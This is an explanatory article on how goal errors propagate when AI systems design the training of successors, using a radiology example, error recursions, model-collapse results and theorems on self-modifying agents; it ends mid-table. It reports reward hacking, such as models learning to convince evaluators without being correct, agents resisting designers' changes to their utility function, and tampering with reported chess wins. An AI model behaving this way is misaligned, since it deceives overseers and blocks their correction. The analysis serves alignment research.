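# Whether goal errors compound or correct themselves when AI systems design the training of other AI systems

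## Two places where goals can diverge in each layer of training

AI developers have begun using existing AI systems to help design new ones. An AI agent may pick the examples another model learns from, write the program that scores that model's answers, or choose the tests it has to pass. The resulting model may then do the same for a successor. If the agent's training method fails to capture what people asked for, or if the model learns something other than what the method rewards, the successor's training starts from a mistake. Whether such mistakes compound, cancel out or get corrected over many rounds is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

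### What a designer of training sets

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train the model, developers choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring its behaviour, and a learning algorithm, which changes the parameters step by step to improve the score. Sometimes the model works through examples with known answers, and the score measures how far its own answers are from them. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, and a program or a human grader rates what it did with a number called the reward. The algorithm then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward only guides how the parameters change, and the trained model does not necessarily end up with high reward as its goal.

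The designer is whatever chooses the training method: a person, a blind search process such as the evolution that produced human goals, or an AI system. The method is everything the designer sets. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) lists the way of acquiring data, the objective, the range of models to search, the optimization algorithm and the criteria for judging the result. For language models, according to *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), data selection determines which examples a model learns from, a curriculum spreads them over the course of training, and reward design sets the feedback on the model's behaviour.

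An AI agent designs training mostly by writing and running code. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) traces the basic loop to Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, a learner trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Other agents in the same survey edit the training code itself. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), coding agents chose training data while the model, the training recipe and the tests stayed fixed. Within ten rounds they matched strong published selection methods, although they mostly tuned variants of one approach and rarely tried a new one. An agent that proposes, runs and tests methods for training another model to behave as intended is called an automated alignment researcher.

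### The design gap and the learning gap

The design gap is the difference between what the designer intends and what its method rewards or teaches. A carmaker wants a car that drives safely and comfortably, but engineers do not know how to express that fully as a score, so they may train the driving model to imitate human drivers. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains how this can favor a dangerous model. On a wide road many slightly different paths are fine, and a model improves its score by predicting the spread of human paths very precisely. Obstacles are rare, so a model that gives a 50% chance to hitting one loses almost nothing on average. A model that is slightly better on wide roads and catastrophically worse at hazards can therefore score higher overall. The paper points out that this failure can remain even when learning involves no error, so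 more examples of the same kind will not remove it.

Design gaps also allow reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure's author intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often.

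The learning gap is the difference between what the method rewards or teaches and the goals the trained system acquires. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns one point for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward in every training maze. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. The effect is easy to produce in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system can also learn another goal in addition to the intended one. *Instrumental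 convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to collect keys as well.

These errors are possible because training selects on behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)).$$

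Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the behaviour they produce. *O*<sub>base</sub> is the objective used in training, and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> is the objective the trained system pursues. Training picks the parameters whose behaviour scores best on *O*<sub>base</sub>. *O*<sub>mesa</sub> affects that score only through the system's behaviour, so any *O*<sub>mesa</sub> that produces the same behaviour on the training data scores equally well.

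The subscripts come from their vocabulary. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm that searches through possible networks. A mesa-optimizer is a network, found by that search, that itself searches for plans or actions that do well on its own objective ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between *O*<sub>base</sub> and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between *O*<sub>base</sub> and *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. The design gap corresponds to outer misalignment and the learning gap to inner misalignment.

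The match is close but not exact. In the 2019 scheme, an inner problem exists only if the trained network runs a search of its own, and Hubinger and colleagues called their account of when that happens speculative. The learning gap is broader and nearer to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls goal misgeneralisation, because it covers any goal a system comes to pursue, by whatever internal means. The designer's side differs more. Hubinger and colleagues mostly have in mind a base optimizer that is a plain algorithm with no goals for what it produces, whereas an AI designer can have goals that are already wrong.

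The boundary between the design gap and the learning gap is partly a matter of convention. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the training data as part of the proxy, their word for the stand-in objective. They would therefore blame a faulty proxy when a cow detector trained on pictures of cows on grass misses cows on sand. Yet this case has the same structure as the red doors, which Hubinger and colleagues place on the inner side. A workable test is to ask how the reward would have scored the failure if it had come up in training. An agent that walked up to a red chair would have earned no reward in the maze, so its error belongs to the learning gap. The dangerous driver's error belongs to the design gap, because that driver would still have scored better on imitation. The designer may still be responsible for preventing a learning gap. A designer with good foresight, meaning the ability to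 predict before training what goals a method will produce, would have painted some of the doors blue.

### A medical example in two layers

A layer consists of one designer, one training method and one trained system. Suppose a hospital asks an AI designer for a model that summarises radiology reports honestly and keeps the radiologist's doubts in. This request is the original intent, and the designer understands and shares it. The designer needs a score that a program can compute many thousands of times, so it uses another language model as a grader to rate how confident each summary sounds. The choice has some basis, because the good summaries were also the confident ones in the few cases the designer checked. The difference between the honesty the designer intends and the confidence the reward favours is **the design gap of layer one**.

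A designer could make this mistake without noticing. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every language-model grader it tested was biased against answers that express uncertainty, so asking a grader for the better summary may already reward confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a reward component designed to reward confidence. Its score is the fraction of a list of eleven words and phrases, including "definitely" and "no doubt", that appears in the answer, capped at one half, so a wrong answer containing six of them gets the maximum.

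The designer in the example does add a safeguard. When a report states that the scan was unreadable, the grader gives no reward to a summary with a definite finding. By chance, the training data contain no unreadable scans. Model A, the finished summariser, learns a general goal of sounding certain, whether or not the scan was readable. The reward would have penalised this, but the case never arose in training. This mismatch between the reward and the learned goal is the **learning gap of layer one**. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar tendency in existing models, which stay highly confident and fail to abstain when clinical information is missing.

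The hospital now asks Model A to design the training of Model B, which is meant to summarise laboratory results with the same honesty. But Model A's own goal is to produce text that sounds certain. The difference between that goal and the original intent is **inherited error**, and it exists before layer two begins.

How much of the error reaches Model B can vary. For example, a model that writes overconfident summaries could still design a sound test of honesty if asked. A layer's carryover factor is the ratio of the error it passes on to the error it inherits. The layer amplifies the error if this factor is above 1 and corrects at least some of it if the factor is below 1.

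Suppose the false certainty from layer one carries over in full to layer two. Model A writes a set of sample summaries and rewards Model B for resembling them. The samples sound certain, as Model A intended. They are also short, so the reward favours leaving out secondary findings, which Model A did not intend. This is **the design gap of layer two**. Every patient in the training data happens to have a single diagnosis, so Model B learns to name exactly one, even for a patient with two, where Model A's own summary would have named both. This is **the learning gap of layer two**. Layer two has therefore added the omissions and the single diagnosis to the false certainty from layer one.

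### The designer or the people as the reference point

If layer two had gone perfectly, Model A would have written a flawless reward for its own goal, and Model B would have acquired exactly that goal. Both gaps in the layer would be zero, and Model B would fully agree with its designer in any comparison. The hospital would still have a second model that states doubtful findings as facts. Alignment with the immediate designer and alignment with the original intent are separate quantities, and they match only when the designer's own goals are right.

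The two divergences can also move in opposite directions. If the laboratory reports in the training data come from human doctors who hedge carefully, Model B may pick up some of that hedging despite the reward. This is a training failure measured against Model A's goal, but an improvement for the hospital. The doctors' reports act as an anchor, which is information about the original intent that enters a layer from outside the chain. Human review and fixed tests can also serve as anchors.

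Pu and colleagues similarly conclude from work on self-revising systems that alignment checks need reference points outside the tested system's control. In one experiment they review, a system's skills and the evaluator of those skills changed together. After the researchers removed the evaluator's anchors, a metric for written reports gave a pass in almost every case.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to measure part of the problem. They express the intention as a large population of specific requirements, train on some, and test on fresh ones drawn independently. Under the constants of their simplest procedure, about 3,500 fresh requirements are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how far success in training overstates success in general. (Their measure is the squared excess over each requirement's acceptable loss, on a scale from 0 to 1.) The guarantee doesn't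 cover whether the requirements express what people want, which they list as an open challenge. This problem is worse in a chain, because if Model A writes the requirements, the procedure measures only Model B's distance from Model A.

### Nested layers and layers in sequence

Some layers sit inside a single training run, where an outer search tunes an inner learner's learning rule while that learner trains. DiscoRL is an example. *GREMLIN* (2026) explains that ordinary algorithms prescribe how experience changes an agent's network, whereas DiscoRL learns a "teacher", a neural rule that takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces its training targets. The outer search improves the teacher by training agents on a collection of games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the rule it found can match or surpass human-designed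 ones on Atari and two other game benchmarks. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of outer search a meta-optimizer.

When layers run in sequence, a finished model trains the next one, as Model A trained Model B. A series of such layers is a chain. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) shows the beginnings of a chain in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The researchers recorded leading models as they trained other models, then used the records to teach two further models to run post-training themselves. On PostTrainBench, a test of this skill, the two scored 16.46 and 29.95, which is 8.74 and 16.87 points above the models they started from.

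Whether layers are nested or run in sequence affects which errors come to light. In a nested run, the outer search repeatedly receives the inner learner's results, so before the run ends it selects against teachers that produce poor players. The outer objective stays as people set it, and the feedback doesn't correct faults in the game score or goals that an agent shows only outside the games. In a sequence, the designer's goals are already fixed when the next layer begins, and that layer's results need not return to the designer.

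The procedure that chooses training methods can change too. Pu and colleagues distinguish between a system's learned behaviour, the choices that govern how it learns, and the procedure that revises those choices. Training a learned optimizer changes the choices that govern learning, but the procedure that revises them stays fixed. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that also revise this procedure and use the revised version in later rounds. In a chain of AI designers, each new designer has its own way of choosing methods, so the people who started the chain cannot count on any part of the procedure staying the same.

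Hubinger and colleagues touched on this position in 2019 when discussing a proposal for AI services that develop other services. A service in the middle of such a chain is a meta-optimizer for the service below it and may be a mesa-optimizer with respect to the one above. They also noted that a base optimizer able to find hidden faults in the systems it trains may itself need to be trained by another optimizer, and the same problem may recur in that training.

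### What can happen to an error along a chain

Inherited error may grow if layers amplify it or keep adding new error in the same direction. It may cancel if a later layer errs the opposite way. For example, Model B's training might make it too hesitant by about as much as Model A was too certain. Correction, unlike cancellation, does not depend on luck. It happens when a designer with good foresight notices the error and designs against it, or when an anchor pulls the layer back towards the original intent. Error may also persist at a bounded size if each layer removes part of what it inherits and adds a little of its own.

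Goal errors could plausibly compound across updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term intent drift for successive updates that shift a system's priorities away from its intended goals. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may deepen with each round. A biased evaluator can also distort selection even if it never changes. According to the survey, however, well-known demonstrations of misbehaviour in individual models do not establish drift across updates.

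*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models repeatedly rewrite text, shifts in its certainty can either accumulate or level off. No training took place between rewrites, so the study is only an analogy for a training chain. Five language models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and scientific findings, and another model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, compared the certainty of each version with the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The effect accumulated on the medical sentences, where one of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. On the scientific findings, most of the shift came with the first rewrite, and later ones added little.

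## How errors add up, cancel or shrink along a chain

Each layer has a design gap and a learning gap, so a chain of ten layers contains twenty gaps. The last system's distance from the original intent depends on how large these gaps are, whether they point in the same direction, and how much of each error the later layers pass on. Simple models with invented numbers can illustrate how much each factor matters, but they cannot predict what real systems will do.

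### Adding errors as displacements

Suppose the original intent is a point and each gap moves the chain's goals one unit in some direction. If all twenty moves are in the same direction, the last system is 20 units from the original intent. If the moves form opposite pairs, they cancel, and the last system has exactly the goals the people wanted. If the directions are random and independent, the moves partly cancel, and the typical distance is the square root of the number of moves, about 4.5.

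Errors are less likely to cancel completely when there are more ways to go wrong. On a line, a random move is as likely to undo the last one as to add to it. But goals can differ in many respects, and errors of unrelated kinds don't offset each other. For example, a model that sounds too certain doesn't become more honest by also leaving out a diagnosis. Such errors behave like moves at right angles to each other, which never cancel. Twenty of these moves, each one unit long, also end about 4.5 units from the start, and this distance doesn't depend on chance.

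Real gaps are unlikely to be fully independent, since successive designers may share training data or graders. If ρ is the average correlation between two gaps (1 when they always point the same way, 0 when they are independent), the typical distance after *n* gaps is

$$D = \sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

With twenty gaps, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the distance from 4.5 to 7.6. With two hundred gaps, or a hundred layers, it raises the distance from 14 to 65. The distance grows with the square root of the number of gaps when they are independent, but almost in proportion to that number when they share even a weak common direction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives an example of how errors can come to share a direction. An AI system writes an inaccurate summary, builds reusable skills on it, and then treats the apparent success of those skills as support for the summary.

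### The chance that every gap is harmless

Distance is a poor measure if most gaps do no harm and a single serious one ruins the outcome. If each gap independently has a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all twenty are harmless is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If the chance for each gap is 95%, it drops to about 36%. For a 90% chance that all twenty are harmless, each gap would need about a 99.5% chance of being harmless.

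Correlation has a different effect here, making failure rarer but much more extensive. If all twenty gaps depend on one common cause, such as a blind spot that every designer shares, they are either all harmless or all harmful, and the chain is harmless with probability 0.99 rather than 0.82. If half of each gap's 1% risk comes from a common cause, the probability is about 0.90. The expected number of harmful gaps is 0.2 in every case, so when failure is rarer, it involves more gaps on average. A common cause may also make failure harder to notice, because comparing systems from different layers does not reveal a fault they all share.

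*The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. This pattern looks more like errors with a common cause than independent errors. However, the steps in that work are actions within a task, so the pattern may not hold for layers of training.

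The calculation also assumes that harm is permanent. It has no place for a later designer that repairs what an earlier one got wrong.

### Carryover and new error

To allow for repair, let *e*<sub>n</sub> be the error after layer *n*. The next layer passes on a fraction *a* of it, the carryover factor, and adds new error *b* from its own two gaps:

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b.$$

For simplicity, suppose that *b* is constant and always points in the same direction as the inherited error. If *a* is below 1, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), where each layer removes as much error as it adds. If *a* is 1, no layer removes any error, so the total grows by *b* at each layer. If *a* is above 1, each layer also enlarges the error it inherits.

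| Carryover *a* | New error *b* in each layer | Initial error | Error after ten layers | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 26 | grows ever faster |
| 1 | 1, then halving | 3 | 5.0 | settles at 5 |
| 0.5 | 1, then halving | 3 | 0.02 | falls to 0 |

In a chain that amplifies errors, the total error keeps growing even if each new error is equally likely to point either way. With *a* = 1.2, the typical error after ten such layers is about 9, compared with about 3 when *a* = 1. The difference arises because later layers magnify the early errors.

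The last two rows of the table show the effect of better foresight. Suppose each designer predicts the results of training twice as well as its predecessor, so that new error halves at every layer. The new errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. With *a* = 1 and an initial error of 3, the total tends to 5. The error levels off, but all of the inherited error remains. The error tends to zero only if carryover is also below 1.

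Reducing new error and removing inherited error are therefore separate tasks. Better foresight could even raise the carryover factor towards 1. In the hospital example, the doctors' hedged reports pulled Model B back towards honesty, and a designer with better foresight might have filtered those reports out.

Carryover can fall below 1 only if the successor's goals depend on something besides the designer's own goals. Goals move back towards the original intent only if this other influence is an anchor, or if the designer wants its own goals corrected. It is disputed whether a system with nearly right goals would want this correction.

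The lasting error also depends on the strength of the anchor. If each new system's goals are a weighted average, with weight *w* on the original intent and the rest on the designer's goals, then *a* = 1 − *w* and the error settles at *b*/*w*. With *b* = 1, the error settles at 10 if *w* is one tenth and at 2 if *w* is one half. If the anchor itself is off by *c* in the same direction, the error settles at *c* + *b*/*w*, so even a very strong anchor does not remove *c*.

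*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification (2025)* derives a similar result for models that repeatedly retrain on their own output after an outside verifier filters it. At first, filtering improves the models by removing random variation. In the long run they converge to the verifier's knowledge, so if the verifier is biased, they move away from the truth.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* has an equation close to the recursion, in which alignment changes at a rate equal to the contribution of deliberate safety work and human-made data, minus a structural drift. No term depends on how aligned the systems currently are, so the equation behaves like a chain with a carryover of 1, where drift does not fade by itself. The paper predicts that human correction will fail where checking costs more than it is worth, where feedback arrives too late, or where the work is too complex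 to check at all, and that synthetic data will dilute the alignment that comes from human data.

An anchor may also have to stay in place indefinitely. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI (2026)* models a population of AI systems that reproduce, first under human control and then without it. Even if control has made the population aligned, alignment eventually disappears once selection stops favouring it, if some fully self-directed systems are present. When alignment is a disadvantage and has no reproductive benefit, it erodes faster the more AI generations fit into one human generation. The cause is selection among competing systems, which doesn't occur in a single line of designers, but it leads to the same need for continuing outside influence.

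### Chains of Bayesian learners

A theorem from research on language shows where a chain can end up when every learner has the same bias. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a series of learners, each of which infers a language from its predecessor's utterances and then produces utterances for the next learner. Every learner starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language before the learner hears any utterances. The learner then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each language's prior probability by the probability of the utterances under that language and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, called the posterior.

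As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first teacher spoke. To see why, suppose that a teacher's hypothesis *h* already follows the prior. The data *d* then appear with their overall probability *P*(*d*), and the learner adopts *h* with probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) \;=\; \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) \;=\; P(h).$$

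The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under *h* sum to 1. So if one generation's hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, the next generation's will be too. A chain that starts from a different distribution moves towards the prior, as long as learners sometimes switch between hypotheses. The prior influences every learner, while the first teacher's data enter the chain only once.

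Griffiths and Kalish leave open what the hypotheses are, so the same mathematics can describe goals. Suppose there are two possible goals, A with prior probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. Each learner sees a single observation of its teacher, which points to the teacher's real goal 90% of the time. If it points to A, the learner's posterior probability for A is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.8}{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2}\approx0.973.$$

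If it points to B, the posterior probability of A is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.308. A learner with an A teacher therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 ≈ 0.906. With a B teacher, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 ≈ 0.374.

Now suppose the original intent is B and the first teacher holds it. The chance that a learner has the wrong goal is 0.374 in the first generation, 0.573 in the second and 0.679 in the third, and it approaches 0.8. These values follow from the same recursion, with *a* = 0.906 − 0.374 = 0.532 and *b* = 0.374. The error grows even though the carryover factor is well below 1, because the shared prior pulls learners away from the original intent just as it would pull them away from a mistake. Low carryover therefore helps only when the learners' own bias favours what people want.

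More data from the teacher only slows this process. With three observations per learner instead of one, carryover rises to about 0.87, but the long-run share of A, the wrong goal, is still 80%. Adding an anchor lowers that share. If each learner sees one observation of its teacher and one directly from the original people, who hold B, the long-run share of A falls to about 43%. With three observations from the original people, it falls to about 7%.

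The result also depends on how learners choose a goal. If each learner adopts the most probable goal instead of sampling, it follows the observation in this example, because even an observation in favour of B makes B more likely than A. Errors in both directions are then equally common, and the long-run share of A is 0.5. Griffiths and Kalish show that learners of this kind reach the same end point for a range of priors. But if the prior for A were above 0.9, every learner would adopt A regardless of the evidence.

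For AI training, the closest counterpart of the prior is whatever makes some goals easier to learn than others. Griffiths and Kalish count the bias of general-purpose learning algorithms as part of the prior. If the same bias acts in every layer, the learning gaps share a direction, and displacements add up fastest in that case. But the theorem assumes that all learners use the same procedure and that teachers only produce examples of what they have learned. An AI designer can select the examples its successor sees or change the learning rule, and the theorem does not cover a chain whose prior changes.

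### Replacing data or accumulating them

Models can also degrade along a chain in which each one trains on text or images that its predecessor generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows to a small part of the original range. The researchers attribute this to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect learning procedures.

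Finite samples alone can cause collapse. A case that makes up one in a thousand examples will be missing from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time. If the next model learns only from that sample and reproduces its frequencies exactly, the case can never return. Shumailov and colleagues prove a related result for a bell curve that is refitted in each generation to a fixed number of samples from the previous one. The curve's variance shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The lost case may be the only one that distinguishes two goals, like the unreadable scans in the hospital example.

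Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on original data, then fine-tuned each later generation on text produced by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the original data lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations used none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of it, the rise was minor.

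Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, responded to an earlier version of this work and to similar studies. They objected that most of these studies throw away old data at each generation, whereas on the internet synthetic data pile up alongside the real data. They compared the two cases in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model fits real data, and every later model fits data that include its predecessors' noisy predictions. With *d* inputs, *T* new examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected error of the *n*th model is

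$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

They credit the formula for replacement to Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. With σ² = 1, ten inputs and 111 examples per generation, the common factor is 10/100 = 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 if each generation's data replace the previous generation's and 0.155 if the data accumulate. After a hundred generations, it is 10 with replacement and 0.163 with accumulation. The error with accumulation never exceeds about 0.164, however many generations there are.

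The error here is a squared distance. Under replacement it grows in proportion to *n*, so the distance grows with the square root of *n*, as it does with independent displacements. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum of these terms stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

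But accumulation does not remove inherited error. The formula for the fitted weights includes all of the first generation's noise, no matter how many generations follow. In terms of the recursion, carryover is 1 and new error shrinks from layer to layer, so the total error stops growing but still includes the original mistake. Fresh real data in each generation might reduce that mistake, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues left this variant to future work.

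The bound also depends on the noise being independent between generations. If every synthetic batch erred in the same direction, the displacements would add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This sum reaches about 1.9 after ten generations and 4.2 after a hundred, and has no upper limit. A bias that all designers share could therefore keep accumulating even if nobody deleted the original data, though more slowly than if new data replaced the old.

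Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a large family of statistical models when datasets are large. The bound holds even though the real data's share falls to 1/*G* by generation *G*. Their proof also assumes that fitting has no systematic error on real data. The extension makes the bound less likely to be peculiar to linear regression, but it doesn't cover shared bias.

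Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained from scratch on simple stories. In a model with 9 million parameters, the prediction loss (lower is better) was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, it had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen slightly to 1.74 under accumulation. A replacement run with an equally large synthetic dataset reached 2.18, so part of the difference came from the larger dataset that accumulation provides. In models that generate images of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

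Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse (2025)* notes that the field has no general definition, and that earlier work found larger models and datasets can amplify collapse. All of these results concern how well a model reproduces data. A model could predict text as well as its predecessor and still have different goals, so a limit on prediction error doesn't limit how far its goals can drift.

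### The same error under a stronger optimizer

The harm from a goal error may change along a chain even if the size of the error stays constant. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually reduces another.

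Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of about 18.8. As it shifts resources towards its objective, it first reaches 5 units of everything, and the total rises to 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. With the same incomplete objective, a weak optimizer that stopped at 5 would have helped the designer, while a stronger one that continued to the end would have left the designer worse off than at the start.

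Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when such a loss is certain. Two conditions matter:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less additional value for the resources it uses, under some further technical conditions.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

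Optimizing an incomplete objective then leaves value below any given level, however low, if the missing attribute can fall far enough. This is true for every optimization algorithm that pushes its objective to the limit.

The theorem describes what happens in this limit and does not compare weaker and stronger optimizers. One can infer from it that more capable systems do more damage with the same error, because they are likely to get closer to the limit and to get there sooner. This matters for chains because later systems may be more capable than earlier ones. As a rough illustration, suppose harm is proportional to error times capability. If each layer removes 10% of the error but raises capability by 20%, harm still grows by 8% per layer and more than doubles over ten layers.

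Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged, which is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to keep updating the objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot also wastes no resources, each small step improves the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, so a faster optimizer needs more frequent correction. The people correcting it also still have to know what they value.

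## Mathematical results on agents that modify themselves or build successors

The recursion above treats the carryover factor as a given number. Other researchers have asked what goals an agent would choose to give its successor. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will tend to keep its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. If so, a designer would pass on the errors in its own goals unchanged but would not deliberately add new ones. Several later papers prove versions of Omohundro's claim for idealized agents, and others show where it fails.

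### Perfectly rational agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function that will govern its next step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a utility function gives every situation a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up its future scores, counting each step γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, and its designers may or may not have built it to take the effects of these changes into account.

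Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of judging a plan:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives everything a score of 1. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to do this. Afterwards it has no reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes. All self-modifications therefore look equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.
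- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would act. It would reject the chess command, because its later self would win fewer games.

For the realistic agent, they prove that self-modification does no harm by the standard of its first utility function:

$$Q_1(h_t,\pi_t(h_t)) = Q_1(h_t,\pi_1(h_t)).$$

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened before step *t*, π<sub>1</sub> is the first policy, π<sub>t</sub> is the policy in force at step *t*, and *Q*<sub>1</sub> is the expected future utility of an action according to the first utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy makes the best possible choices, including its choice of the next policy. If the next policy would act badly after some observation, appointing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original, because the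 agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. The current policy would therefore not appoint it, so the next policy must also make the best choices, and so must every later one.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that would modify itself only for a strict gain will never do so. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that condition. Their agent may make changes that bring no gain, but these changes are harmless.

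Under the theorem, an agent keeps its initial utility function and passes it on to its successors, even if that function does not match what its human designers intended. Everitt and colleagues note that if the function was badly specified, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. An agent that is supposed to learn its values from people may even modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, since this changes the information the agent receives, not its utility function.

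### Agents that are almost rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but allow the agent to make slightly suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world, or discount the future too heavily. The damage can grow exponentially only when the agent makes suboptimal choices.

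They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has an expected value within ε of the best possible. If an agent meets this standard at the start and can modify itself, its expected loss at step *t*, counting only what happens from then on, can be nearly as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This is because a loss of δ at step *t* is discounted to γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ in the agent's calculation at step 1. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε in that calculation, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The second term is the largest possible loss.

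Their worst case has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and a series of policies that each appoint the next. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the first 44 policies can choose the good action and all later ones the bad action. At step 45, the agent is about to lose all 10 units of value. Discounted to step 1, that loss is only 0.097, so the first agent was within its tolerance when it started the series.

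The table gives the upper bounds for all four imperfections. The maximum total is 10 in the first three rows and 100 in the last, where the correct discount factor is 0.99.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | $\min(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\,1/(1-\gamma))$ | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, 10 from step 45 |
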